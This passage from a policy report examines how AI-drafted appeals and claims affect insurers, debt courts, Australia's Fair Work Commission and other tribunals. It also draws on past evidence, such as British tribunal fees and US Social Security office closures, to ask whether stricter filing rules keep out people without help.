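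So far, the Medicare Advantage figures do not show this happening. Requests per member fell slightly, from 1.8 in 2023 to 1.7 in 2024, and UnitedHealth reduced the number of services that need approval. In June 2025 more than 50 insurers promised to do the same, though KFF says there is little information about what they have changed. The denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, but it had been 7.4% in 2022.

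### Appeal tools for patients

Several companies and charities now sell or give away programs that write appeals. Claimable charges $50 for a letter with medical and legal arguments, and its founder puts its success rate at 75%, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that the program covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, and that it draws only on a selected set of studies, laws, policies and earlier appeals to keep it from inventing things. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, offers a similar service for free.

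The 75% success rate is Claimable's own figure and, like DoNotPay's for parking tickets, has no comparison group. It is more than double the rate for marketplace appeals but lower than the rate for Medicare Advantage appeals, and Claimable chose which treatments to cover. For now, the program's main benefit may be getting people to appeal at all.

It can also be unclear whether AI changed the outcome of an individual case. A Pennsylvania woman named Reisen won approval for her medication on her third appeal, after Counterforce's program had written her an 11-page letter. According to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025), her insurer said that a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis and that AI had not influenced the final decision. The letter could still have helped in a sense, since the insurer might never have found its mistake if she had given up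 after the second refusal.

Better letters may matter less than they seem to. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a research project on teaching software to read coverage rules, notes that some reviewers pay appeal letters little attention. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three AI models write 135 letters for invented patients. Every model averaged more than 11.6 out of 12 on a scale covering medical argument, accuracy and tone, but the letters often lacked billing codes and did not say how long the approval should last. These omissions are small, but insurers deny many more claims for administrative reasons than for medical ones. The models differed most in how well they anticipated the insurer's grounds for refusal, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the prompt. The insurer writes the criteria for refusal,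 which is the kind of advantage Galanter ascribed to regular parties.

Doctors' offices, which prepare most requests, have similar tools. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which each side's software keeps answering the other's. They thought AI could lower each organisation's costs without lowering the total. PHTI's evidence for this is what participants said, not measurements. A request now costs the two sides together about $70 a round. If AI halved that but turned one round into three, the request would cost $105 and the patient would wait longer. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41% of people with a prior authorization denial said it had delayed their care.

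Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, expects insurers to answer patients' AI with more of their own. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, she argues for preventing illegal denials. Software could also help prevent denials, sparing patients the need to appeal. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a system that checks a prescription against the insurer's rules while the doctor is writing it cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%, according to the company behind the system.

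### Lawsuits in bulk

Debt collectors were filing lawsuits in bulk at low cost long before chatbots existed. They buy or manage thousands of unpaid accounts, and software can turn a list of names and balances into nearly identical lawsuits. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a Georgia law firm, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 debt lawsuits in two years, or about 260 every working day. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2020 that debt suits in American courts had grown from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Where data existed, more than 70% ended in a default judgment, which a court enters when the defendant does not respond. Fewer than one defendant in ten had a lawyer.

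Evictions followed a similar pattern. In the county that includes most of Atlanta, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that large corporate owners of rental houses were 68% more likely than small landlords to file for eviction, after adjusting for property and neighbourhood. The sociologist Matthew Desmond reported that about 70% of tenants summoned to eviction court in Milwaukee did not appear.

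Many of these defendants did owe the money, so a default does not prove that the result was unjust. But the collectors did not need to write better than the defendants, because most defendants wrote nothing. Similarly, a refused benefit or a denied insurance claim stands if the person does not respond. AI could help people respond, as it helps them complain, if they open the letter and ask. There is little sign of this in the federal courts, where self-represented defendants have not become more common. But federal courts hear few debt and eviction cases, so state courts may be different.

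### Employers, lenders and public bodies that have to answer

When the individual starts the dispute, the institution may gain less from AI drafting than the claimant does. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert describes working in the summer of 2025 at a Minneapolis firm that defended lawsuits. Complaints from people without lawyers looked more professional but were often legally unsound. The firm still had to check every citation and answer every claim, because leaving one unanswered could concede it. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies describe similar suits, with invented citations and discredited arguments.

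Public bodies in Britain have the same complaint. The law firm CMS reports in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that schools and other organisations now receive long, forceful letters that misstate the law. It sees an "uneven playing field" that favours complainants, who can quickly send several rounds of argument while the organisation still has to investigate and give reasons. The firm advises caution about using AI to reply, because the replies might disclose confidential information, contain errors or sound so impersonal that they worsen the conflict.

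These accounts come from people who work for the respondents, and none measures the extra work, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a school spends ten hours on a parent's complaint: two reading it, six interviewing staff and checking records, and two writing the reply. If AI halves the reading and writing, the complaint still takes eight hours. The parent's work may have fallen from three hours to twenty minutes. If that leads to 50% more complaints, the school's total workload rises by 20%, despite its own use of AI. Better software could remove some of CMS's objections, but the school would still have to interview its staff.

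Much less is known about employers. The estimates of AI use from members of Australia's Fair Work Commission do not separate employers from workers. Shah and Levy's view that people who already write well gain least fits a large employer with lawyers, which saves time but was already sending good replies. It is a worse fit for a café owner answering her first dismissal claim, who may need a chatbot as much as the worker does. Some of the institutions' gains from AI may therefore go to small employers, who are rarely parties to disputes.

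The same company can gain from cheap drafting in one dispute and lose from it in another. A lender must investigate the account when a customer complains, but the customer must respond when the lender sues her over a debt. For insurers and agencies, investigating a claim costs more than writing the refusal, so their gain depends on whether they can skip the investigation. A PIP refusal still follows a health assessment and a case manager's scoring, so cheaper letters alone would not let DWP refuse many more people, and automating the assessment would be a bigger change.

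Medicare has been testing something close to that since January 2026. Its WISeR trial uses private contractors with AI to decide prior authorization requests in six states for selected services, including nerve stimulators and treatments for chronic wounds. Officials say that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, and Medicare pays the contractors a share of the spending they avert. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Such complaints cannot show how many refusals were wrong. If the contractors do refuse too much, appeals may not reveal it, because people appealed only 6.4% of refusals in this part of Medicare in 2022. Of those appeals, 28.7% succeeded.

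## How tribunals, ombudsmen and courts have responded to AI-drafted claims

Faster drafting helps a tribunal less than it helps an insurer, because the tribunal still has to open a file for every claim, let the other side reply and work towards a settlement or a decision, even if the claim took ten minutes to write. Australia's Fair Work Commission has published an unusually full account of its caseload growth and its response. Some of its measures make claiming harder, some make it easier, and others only help staff process more files.

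### Fifty thousand applications a year

The Fair Work Commission long received 30,000 to 31,000 applications a year, except during a period of the pandemic. According to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026), Justice Hatcher told Queensland lawyers in May that the total had then jumped to 40,190, and to about 44,000 in the year to June 2025. He expected 53,000 to 54,000 the following year. The Commission had already received 44,039 by the end of April, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026).

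Growth varies a good deal by type of claim. The table compares the 2024–25 totals with the first quarter of 2025–26 multiplied by four. The figures come from Human Resources Director's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup* and from emails that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law.

| Type of application | 2024–25 | First quarter of 2025–26, times four | Change |
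|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair dismissal | 16,500 | 19,500 | +18% |
| General protections, involving dismissal | 6,200 | 8,500 | +37% |
| General protections, other | 1,600 | 2,800 | +74% |
| Everything else | 19,800 | 24,300 | +23% |
| All | 44,100 | 55,000 | +25% |

General protections claims grew fastest, as one would expect if chatbots were suggesting them to workers who hadn't been employed long enough to claim unfair dismissal. HWL Ebsworth's *Fair Work Commission to reform general protections dismissal application process* also infers that many of these claims stand in for unfair dismissal claims. But the last category also grew faster than unfair dismissal, and it includes employers' and unions' applications to approve workplace agreements, which dismissed workers have no reason to file. One quarter is a rough guide to a year, so the 23% could shrink. Even so, dismissed workers do not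 account for all of the growth.

### Why the Commission blames AI

Hatcher said the Commission first attributed the rise in claims to the pandemic's lingering effect on the labour market, but dropped that theory when the rise went on for too long. Dismissal claims had historically followed the labour market, rising with redundancies. In *President's statement*, Hatcher (2026) explained that this link had broken down over the past few years, at about the time that popular AI tools appeared, and that AI-style language had become widespread in applications. In a February speech quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he called AI "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn" about the main cause.

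The language of the applications shows that applicants use AI, but not that AI led them to apply. The broken link between application numbers and the labour market is better evidence of that, because it suggests that a larger share of people who lose their jobs now file. The Sydney Morning Herald's *How AI Is Helping Workers Take On Their Bosses in Workplace Disputes* (2026) reports the Commission's rough calculation that 84% of people contested their dismissals in the year to February 2024, up from nearly 76% the year before.

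That figure is hard to take literally. From a starting point of 76%, claims could grow by at most a third unless employers dismissed more people. But in the second half of 2025, unfair dismissal claims were 41% above their three-year average, and general protections claims involving dismissal were 62% above theirs. The percentage probably compares claims with an official count of job losses that leaves out many people who can claim. If so, the direction of the change is more informative than the level.

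The increases in applications also don't closely track chatbot use, which presumably grew throughout. Applications rose by about 9,000 in 2023–24, by 4,000 the next year and by 9,000 or more the year after. Something besides AI probably contributed to the first jump. Two packages of legislation, "Secure Jobs, Better Pay" and "Closing Loopholes", changed workplace law in those years, though Hatcher does not think they were "principal drivers". The pandemic affects the comparison too. According to the released emails, earlier peaks in unfair dismissal claims, in 2020–21 and 2022–23, came from workers who lost their jobs over vaccination.

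AI probably caused a large part of the increase in dismissal claims, but the evidence does not support attributing the whole 70% rise in workload to it. Hatcher's own written statement is more cautious, describing AI as the principal cause only as an inference.

### Claims, money and delay

The Commission's delays have causes other than the number of applications it receives. Employers can object that the Commission has no power to deal with a general protections claim, for example because the worker resigned. In June 2023, following a Federal Court ruling in *Milford*, the Commission began requiring a member to rule on such an objection before the two sides could meet to discuss a settlement. Members decided about 1,400 of these objections between July 2023 and December 2025, and some needed a hearing and a written decision. The Commission has also had to run several large cases on pay and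 conditions.

Its budget is also shrinking. Hatcher put its funding at about A$111 million in 2024–25, with cuts in each of the following two years, and said it had to reduce spending by about 11%. If applications are 75% above their level of three years ago, an 11% cut leaves roughly half as much money for each one.

In March 2026 the general manager, Murray Furlong, told the department by email that staff were processing 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. Members and staff had about 8,100 matters on hand at the end of January, up from about 5,400 a year earlier. Roughly 50,000 applications arrive in a year, so the number on hand rose by half even though members and staff finished only about one in twenty fewer matters than they received. The share of decisions issued within 12 weeks had also begun to fall by February, according to iTnews.

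The files also take longer to deal with. Hatcher described AI-generated notices of appeal that list many grounds, each of which a member has to address. He added that it had become harder to quickly identify cases without reasonable prospects. Etherington described the same loss of a useful signal.

### Disclosing, checking and signing

The Commission's best-known response is a set of rules that took effect on 20 October 2026. Suppose the worker whose manager sacked her a week after she queried her overtime uses a free chatbot to write her application and witness statement. As Campbell explains in *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers* (2026), she must state in each document that she used AI and how. She must check that every fact and piece of evidence exists, that every case and statute exists and supports her point, and that every quotation comes from the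 source she names. She must then declare that she has done so. Asking the same chatbot or another one to review the document does not count as checking.

Her witness statement must also reflect her own knowledge, in her own words, and she must declare it true to the best of her knowledge. If the chatbot has invented a conversation with her manager, as it did in Hatcher's experiment, she has to take it out.

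The rules do not apply to someone who uses AI only to correct spelling and grammar or to format a document. The Fair Work Commission's March draft, *Guidance Note* (2026), also defined generative AI to exclude search engines and legal research software that only find existing material. It listed free sources for checking the law: the Commission's guides to its case law, its database of decisions, a public archive of court judgments and the federal register of legislation.

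The Commission tightened the rules between the draft and the final version.

| | Draft, March 2026 | In force since 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State that AI was used | State that AI was used, and how |
| Witness statements | Own knowledge, and true | Own knowledge, own words, and true |
| Links to every case cited | Lawyers and paid agents | Lawyers and professional representatives, including an employer's own HR adviser |

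The duty to add links, in the last row, is one of the few rules that require more of the experienced side. A link lets a reader confirm in seconds that a case exists. In a March statement, Hatcher asked for views on extending the duty to everyone, but noted a concern that people without representatives might have difficulty adding links. The final rules still exempt them, including a café owner who answers a dismissal claim herself, but not a large employer's HR adviser.

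If a party breaks the rules, the Commission may give the document less weight or ignore it, order the party to pay the other side's costs, or dismiss the case. Each side normally pays its own costs at the Commission, so a costs order is a serious threat to someone who has just lost a job. Knowingly giving the Commission false information was already an offence, punishable by up to 12 months in prison. The draft form in the Fair Work Commission's *Exposure draft* (2026) puts the warning about costs and dismissal beside the question about AI, so applicants will read it before they answer.

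That placement could discourage honest answers, since Pivot found that fear of a penalty makes applicants less willing to admit using AI. The draft included a reassurance that disclosure would not change how the Commission treats the merits of a document, as long as its author followed the rules.

The checking duty brings back some of the effort that AI removed, and longer documents take more checking. If each case takes ten minutes to look up and read, a submission citing 12 cases needs two hours of checking and one citing two cases needs 20 minutes. The worker therefore has a reason to ask her chatbot for a shorter argument, which also saves time for the employer and the Commission. But someone who ticks the box without checking spends no extra time, and the Commission finds out only if it or the employer looks up the citations.

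Tinashe Makamure, an employment lawyer whom Campbell quotes, thinks the rules strike the right balance because they put self-represented workers on notice. She says the volume of misconceived material has raised costs for businesses and caused delays that hurt people with legitimate claims. Brittany Byrne of the advice firm Citation Legal reminds employers that the rules "cut both ways". Some losses so far have been small, such as the A$1,230 that relying on AI cost one worker, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

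### Longer forms and shorter conferences

Hatcher said it is "a win in terms of access to justice" when an AI tool tells a dismissed worker within minutes that the Commission exists, what the criteria are and that she has 21 days to apply. But he told the Queensland lawyers that the Commission must be "more ruthless" with people who bring cases that never had a realistic prospect of success, because those cases take time from claims with merit.

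The Commission began with general protections claims involving dismissal. It redesigned the application and response forms so that both sides have to explain their case more fully. This requires more effort from everyone who files, though Hatcher conceded that a cynic would expect AI to meet the new form's demands.

Staff now pass late general protections claims to a member, who may dismiss them more quickly by deciding on the application alone, without asking the employer to respond. A worker who was ill for the first three weeks would be wise to say so in the application, because she may not get another chance.

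The Commission has also changed its conferences. It generally cannot decide a general protections dispute over a dismissal unless both sides agree. It holds a conference to seek a settlement and, if that fails, issues a certificate that allows the worker to go to court. Under the new model, the member or conciliator reads the file beforehand, then asks what each side wants and whether it will make an offer. There are no opening statements or debate about who is right. If either side does not want to settle, the conference ends. Hatcher warned lawyers not to bluff, because they might be disconnected 30 seconds later.

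The new format makes a polished argument matter less, whoever wrote it, and leaves little room for the sudden changes of position that conciliators described to Pivot. It also makes it more important to know what a claim is worth. An employer's lawyer has a good idea of the usual range, but a worker may have only her chatbot's figure, which in Hatcher's experiment was up to A$40,000 for a case without reasonable prospects. A worker whose conference ends quickly must drop the claim or take it to court, so some of the Commission's time savings may mean more work for the courts.

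### Early calls and plain explanations

Other changes make the process easier to use. In a trial that began with general protections claims, dispute resolution officers aim to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has replied. They explain what the law covers, try to settle the dispute informally, and hold a conference only if needed. The Commission extended the trial to September 2026 after early results showed it could close many cases quickly. Business Chamber Queensland's *Why general protections claims now require immediate attention* (2026) advises employers to expect substantive discussions much sooner than before.

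Such a call could tell the worker with the overtime query that the law protects her only if her employer dismissed her for a prohibited reason. A careful chatbot user finds this out for herself, whereas the call would inform the worker without her having to ask, as the fuller letter did in Dallas. But Commission staff may give only general information, so the officer can explain the test but cannot advise her on whether she meets it. The speed of the trial is also hard to interpret. A case may close early because the parties settled, because the worker understood that she had no claim, or because a call from an official discouraged her.

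The Fair Work Commission published a web page and a short video with its rules, according to its *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). They explain how AI can help someone prepare a case and what the risks are, and the Commission based them on Pivot's interviews with users. Because the Commission accepts that applicants will use AI and does not tell them to avoid it, it can teach them to check what AI produces, which is the one thing that separates Pivot's careful users from the dependent ones.

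### Online filing and the Commission's own AI

Online filing mainly saves the Commission money. By May 2026, about 73% of dismissal applications already came through its MyFWC portal, and it wants close to 99%. It planned to withdraw the paper forms except for people who need them for accessibility reasons. Human Resources Director's *Fair Work Commission rule changes proposed for Australia's workplaces* describes the draft rules on electronic filing that followed in June. At the early 2025–26 filing rate, the remaining 27% would be about 7,500 applications a year. Some of these come from lawyers and other regular users, whom the Commission has asked to switch, and others from people who find websites difficult to use.

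Since October, claimants have also been able to use the portal to follow a dismissal case from beginning to end, including documents, directions and decisions (McNamara, *AI, admin, and accessibility*, 2026). A worker who represents herself can see what she has to do next without telephoning, if she has an account and checks it.

The Commission's own AI projects are less directly involved with claims. It has been developing an assistant that compares the clauses of proposed workplace agreements with the legal minimum and flags possible problems for specialist staff. It is also considering an AI voice agent that would answer helpline calls first and redirect callers who need a different organisation. Many callers ask for legal advice, which staff cannot give, and the agent would leave staff more time for other callers. According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, the Commission disclosed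 in October that it also uses AI agents for administrative tasks. It rules out generative AI for decisions under the workplace laws.

None of these tools sorts dismissal claims into strong and weak ones. They could speed up those claims indirectly by freeing staff from other work, and they pose less risk of a wrong refusal than the software that health insurers use. They barely change the Commission's slowest task, which is a member reading a file and deciding.

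In February, Hatcher asked for wider powers to dismiss cases that lack reasonable prospects or that a party fails to pursue. Parliament has provided some relief of a different kind. VGSO, the Victorian government's legal office, explains in *Key changes to Fair Work Act and Fair Work Commission procedures* (2026) that amendments effective from 6 July 2026 aligned jurisdictional objections in general protections dismissal cases with those in unfair dismissal cases. VGSO attributes the changes partly to AI, although the *Milford* objections they address arose from a court ruling.

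### Other courts and ombudsmen

Few other bodies have been as definite about the cause. The Federal Court of Australia assigned 861 cases involving self-represented people to its judges in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, which *Federal Court fields major uptick in self-litigated cases* (So, 2026) describes as a near doubling. *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the court's figures do not link the increase to AI. The Commission could compare its caseload with redundancies, but a court that hears many kinds of case has no single outside measure of how many to expect.

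New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority have reported patterns similar to the Commission's, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). The Australian authority is a free ombudsman service for consumers, the sort of body that Guy and Tomlinson expected AI to affect first.

Ombudsmen of this kind can absorb extra complaints more easily than the Commission because financial firms pay for them. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, gets part of its income from case fees paid by firms, so more complaints bring in more money for staff. The Commission's budget is falling while its applications rise. The same increase in AI-drafted claims could therefore lead one body to hire staff and the other to lengthen its forms.

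Bodies also differ in how they treat invented citations. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman appealing to a British tribunal against a tax penalty, without a lawyer, cited nine supporting decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she had not known this and did not punish her for the citations. It rejected her appeal because she had no reasonable excuse for the tax failure. The US Government Accountability Office, which hears firms' protests against federal contract awards, was stricter in 2025. It dismissed a protest by Oready, a company that had repeatedly cited nonexistent decisions.

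The two cases are consistent if the test is whether the party had reason to know better. The Commission's declaration makes that easier to establish, because an applicant who signs to say she has checked every case cannot plausibly claim she did not know she had to, even if she did not understand how.

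## Whether higher requirements hurt people who have no help

Rules for AI-drafted claims are too new for anyone to have measured whom they keep out. The Fair Work Commission's rules took effect only in October 2026, and its figures will never include people who looked at the new form and gave up. Governments and courts were raising their requirements long before chatbots, and researchers could sometimes compare who came forward before and after each change. Each of those earlier changes only partly resembles today's rules.

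### Tribunal fees in Britain

Until July 2013, workers in Britain could take a dispute to an employment tribunal for free. The government then introduced one fee to file a claim and another before the hearing. These were £160 and £230 for unpaid wages, and £250 and £950 for unfair dismissal or discrimination. The main aim was to make users pay part of the tribunals' costs, but ministers also hoped to discourage weak claims.

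The Ministry of Justice's 2017 *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* counted about 54,000 claims by individuals in the year before the fees were introduced and 18,000 in the first full year afterward. Its economic model suggested that the recovering economy alone would have reduced claims by only about 8%. Claims more than doubled within a year of the fees ending in 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *A Journey to Justice*. Some of the missing claims were settled instead, because from spring 2014 workers had to contact Acas, the state conciliation service, before filing. But most of the fall came earlier. Adams and Prassl's *Vexatious Claims* shows that new cases had already dropped by 65% between the third and fourth quarters of 2013.

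The success rate of claims fell from 16% in June 2013 to 12% in January 2014, and had recovered only to about 13% by September 2015. It should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred bogus claims. One minister, Matthew Hancock, had cited the drop in claims as evidence that dishonest workers had been bringing such claims. The share of claims that failed also rose, but the Ministry of Justice noted that it had been rising before the fees and concluded that outcomes had not changed significantly. Even on that reading, the fees deterred strong claims about as much as weak ones. Multiplying the number of claims by the success rates gives roughly 8,600 successful claims a year before the fees and 2,200 after. These totals are approximate because the rates count complaints, and one claim can contain several.

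Employers' behaviour may also have affected the success rate. Adams and Prassl report that some employers stopped making early offers and waited to see whether the worker would pay the hearing fee. One judge said his law firm was telling employers they ran much less risk of a claim if they ignored former staff who asked for unpaid wages. The fee, which only claimants paid, therefore gave a further advantage to employers, who were already the stronger side.

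Fees are also a poor test of merit because they deter small claims more than weak ones. In the invented example below, half of winners receive their award and their fee back, and the other half receive nothing. This is slightly harsher than the real record, in which about half were paid in full and a third got nothing.

| | Strong claim for unpaid wages | Weak discrimination claim |
|---|---|---|
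| Award | £500 | £14,000 |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 20% |
| Expected gain with no fee | £200 | £1,400 |
| Fee | £390 | £1,200 |
| Expected gain with the fee | −£34 | £320 |

The person with the strong claim gives up while the person with the weak one goes ahead. Awards changed as expected. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards under £3,000, and by 2015/16 only 8% did. In survey data from before the fees, Adams and Prassl also found that people with low expected awards were more likely to say a fee would influence them, even after adjusting for the merits of their claims. So were younger people and those on low incomes.

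In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), all seven UK Supreme Court judges held that employment tribunal fees were unlawful. The government had argued that nobody had testified to being unable to pay, and that households could save up by cutting other spending. A single mother earning £27,264 a year would have had to spend nothing on clothes, personal goods or a social life for two months to pursue a wages claim, or for three and a half months to pursue a dismissal claim. The judges replied that people can afford a fee only if they can pay it without giving up ordinary and reasonable spending for long periods. They found that the fall in claims was large and persistent enough to show that some people could not.

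The judges added that a fee people can afford may still shut them out by making a claim pointless. No sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless they were almost certain of winning, recovering the fee and collecting the award. However, the judges accepted that fees can be lawful and that deterring frivolous cases can improve access to justice overall. They objected that the government had not shown that fees this high were necessary.

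Tribunal fees are a close comparison for today's dismissal claims in subject matter, but they are less similar as a hurdle. A chatbot makes writing easier but doesn't help a claimant pay £1,200, so a fee would hold back both AI users and claimants without help.

### Closing the offices that helped people apply

*Who Is Screened Out* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) bears more directly on missing help. It examines 118 closures of Social Security field offices in the United States. Staff there help people apply for disability benefits, but examiners elsewhere decide the claims, so a closure makes applying harder without changing the rules or the decision-maker. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

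Applications fell by 10% and awards by 16%. Awards would have fallen by less than applications if the extra difficulty had mainly deterred people with hopeless cases. In a typical affected area, 3.3 fewer people applied each quarter and 2.6 fewer received a benefit. This implies that nearly four in five of the people who stayed away would have qualified, while about 55% of applicants in the comparison areas did qualify.

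| What happened to applicants of this kind | Fall in applications after a closure |
|---|---|
| Never won the benefit | 5% |
| Lost at first, then won on appeal | 34% |
| Won at first, with some prospect of recovery | 17% |
| Won at first, with almost no prospect of recovery | 3% |

The closures hardly affected the most severely disabled people, perhaps because relatives or hospitals applied for them. The effect was largest among people who would have needed an appeal to win, and they also have the most to gain from an advocacy tool. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Some people turned to representatives. The number who applied with one rose by 26%, though from a small base, while the number who applied without one fell by 14%.

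Hurdles don't always screen out the people in most need. Deshpande and Li cite an Indonesian experiment in which making households apply in person for a welfare programme screened out better-off families, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. In an American trial, help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments, which suggests the application process had been screening out people with less need. The effect probably depends on the kind of effort required. Queuing deters busy, well-paid people more, while assembling medical records and filling in long forms is harder for people who are ill or left school early.

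The judgement that closures kept out the wrong people also depends on the standard of disability used. Under the government's standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures' social costs were more than five times their benefits. If only the most severely disabled deserved support, the closures would have done more good than harm.

Institutions' new rules add work, whereas the office closures removed help, but the effect on someone with no adviser or software is much the same. The main difference is that the closures happened before chatbots. Today some applicants could replace part of an office's help with a free AI tool, and the harm would fall more heavily on those who could not.

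### Asking for more facts at the start

The Fair Work Commission's longer forms have a rough precedent in the US federal courts. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court required a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Under the earlier test, a judge dismissed a complaint only if no set of facts could support it.

Patricia Hatamyar, a law professor, found that judges granted 46% of motions to dismiss before *Twombly* and 56% after *Iqbal*. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found in 2011 that defendants were filing more of these motions, but that judges were mostly no more likely to grant one without giving the plaintiff another chance. Its study left out people without lawyers, so this better-known, reassuring result doesn't cover them. Hatamyar's sample included them, and they lost these motions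 more often than people with lawyers. But defendants choose when to file a motion, so the share granted could have risen because those choices changed, even if judges ruled as before.

Judges must read a self-represented plaintiff's complaint generously, which softens the rule. But they can't fill in missing facts, which the other side often has. A worker who suspects that her manager fired her for questioning her overtime has not seen the manager's emails. The law professor Alexander Reinert looked at older cases and found that complaints with so little detail that a judge might now dismiss them had succeeded about as often as more detailed ones. If that is right, the amount of detail someone can give when filing is a weak guide to the strength of the claim.

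These rulings are a better guide to employment and discrimination disputes than to benefit appeals, where the agency already has a file and the tribunal asks the questions. A longer form is also harder for unassisted claimants than for AI users, unless its questions help the unassisted claimants decide what to write.

### Charging the firms that file in bulk

Institutions can also charge fees only to professional filers. Since April 2025 the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims companies and other paid representatives £250 for each complaint after their first ten in a year. The charge drops to £75 if the consumer wins. People who complain for themselves don't pay, and neither do charities or relatives who help them.

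Because the charge depends on the result, it should deter weak complaints more than strong ones. If a firm keeps a quarter of any compensation, it expects to earn £400 and pay £180 in charges on a £4,000 complaint with a 40% chance of success. With a 10% chance, it expects to earn £100 and pay about £233, so it turns the client away. The charge still penalises small complaints. On a £1,000 complaint with a 40% chance of success, the firm would expect to earn £100 and pay £180.

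The rejected client can still complain for free, unlike a worker facing a tribunal fee. She may need help, and a chatbot could draft the letter. A company that sells drafting software but represents no one would not pay the charge.

The Netherlands targeted the income of similar firms, which handled homeowners' objections to official property valuations at no charge to the owner. The firms relied on the contribution to legal costs that municipalities pay when an objection succeeds. Since 2024, the law has cut that contribution to a quarter of the usual amount or less and required municipalities to pay it to the owner instead of the firm.

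An owner who writes her own objection loses nothing by this. But the Dallas experiments suggest that many owners never object unless someone brings them a prepared argument, and the Dutch firms had a financial reason to do that. If the firms stop taking cheaper homes first, as a fixed payment per case suggests they would, the owners who depended on them may stop objecting. Neither reform would be easy to apply to AI-drafted claims, most of which come from individuals who each file once.

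### Who bears each kind of rule

The table gives a rough judgement of who bears the burden of current measures. Representatives can handle most of these measures as part of their job.

| Measure | AI users | Unassisted claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | Little work, some fear of prejudice | None |
| Checking AI output | Hours, if there are many citations | None |
| Length limits | Very little | Little, unless the story is long |
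| Online-only filing | Very little | Heavy for people who are offline |
| Costs orders | Risk of paying for mistakes | Fear of paying, even with a sound claim |
| Fees | Full cost, with help to seek a waiver | Full cost, and another form to seek a waiver |
| Longer waits | The same wait, often with less effort spent | The same wait |

Disclosure and checking duties are the only measures here that apply to AI users alone, so they risk widening the gap among those users. The Fair Work Commission's March draft, for instance, told people not to enter personal information about others in the case into public chatbots, or into any AI that may not keep it secure. A worker complaining about her manager would have to remove names and identifying details first, while an employer's law firm with a secure system would have less to do. In a submission to the Commission, the Law Council of Australia supported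 the rules but suggested more discretion at first, particularly for parties without legal support.

Chatbots shorten documents as easily as they produce long ones, so a length limit mainly burdens people who write without them. Someone who has written eleven pages by hand about three years of bullying, and must discard seven, may cut the incident that mattered most. Limiting only the legal argument, with separate space for the facts, would avoid most of this problem.

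Online-only filing does not discourage AI-drafted claims, since anyone with a chatbot is already online. The American office closures suggest how much it could harm other people. The number of applicants fell by 7% for the disability insurance programme, which took applications online. It fell by 14% among adults applying to the programme for poor disabled people, which had no online form. An online route therefore seems to help, but it did not replace the office even for the insured group, who were better off on average. More people are online now than in the years Deshpande and Li studied, so the drop would probably be smaller today.

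The threat of a costs order works by frightening people, so its effect depends on how they judge their own chances. Someone whose chatbot has told her she will win will discount the warning, while an anxious person with a sound claim may be deterred. The threat also means little to a large employer or to someone with no money to lose. Limiting costs orders to people who knowingly ignored a clear rule reduces the problem, provided that the form states this limit.

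Applying for a fee waiver is also a hurdle. The British government expected at least 24% of tribunal claimants to get their fees waived in full and another 53% in part, but by early 2016 only 29% had received any waiver. Only about a quarter of waiver applications on smaller claims succeeded at first, against 64% by early 2016. People with savings of £3,000 did not qualify, even if the money was a redundancy payment they were living on. A chatbot could explain these conditions and help with the form, so a fee with a complicated waiver may cost unassisted claimants more than AI users with the same income.

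Waits can grow longer without a new rule or an announcement. When an American office closed, its applicants went to neighbouring offices, where waits rose by about three minutes and applications took about two days longer to process. People who lived near those offices still had the same office as before, yet their applications fell by 4.6% and their awards by 9.3%. Of the fall in the areas that lost their office, Deshpande and Li attribute 54% to this kind of congestion and only 4% to the longer drive. Delays this small seem unlikely to deter many people by themselves, and may be a sign of other problems, such as unanswered telephones.

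This is the best available evidence that a surge of claims from some people can push out others whose own behavior hasn't changed. If AI doubles an institution's caseload and the institution keeps the same procedures, it has in effect raised its requirements, and the people this deters may be the ones with good claims.

### Whether screening speeds up good claims

Supporters of stricter rules can use that evidence. If hopeless claims take time from good ones, as Hatcher argued, removing them should also benefit people who have a strong case and no help. The argument is sound if the rule removes mostly hopeless claims. How selective the rule has to be depends on how much some claimants lose by giving up and how much others gain by waiting less.

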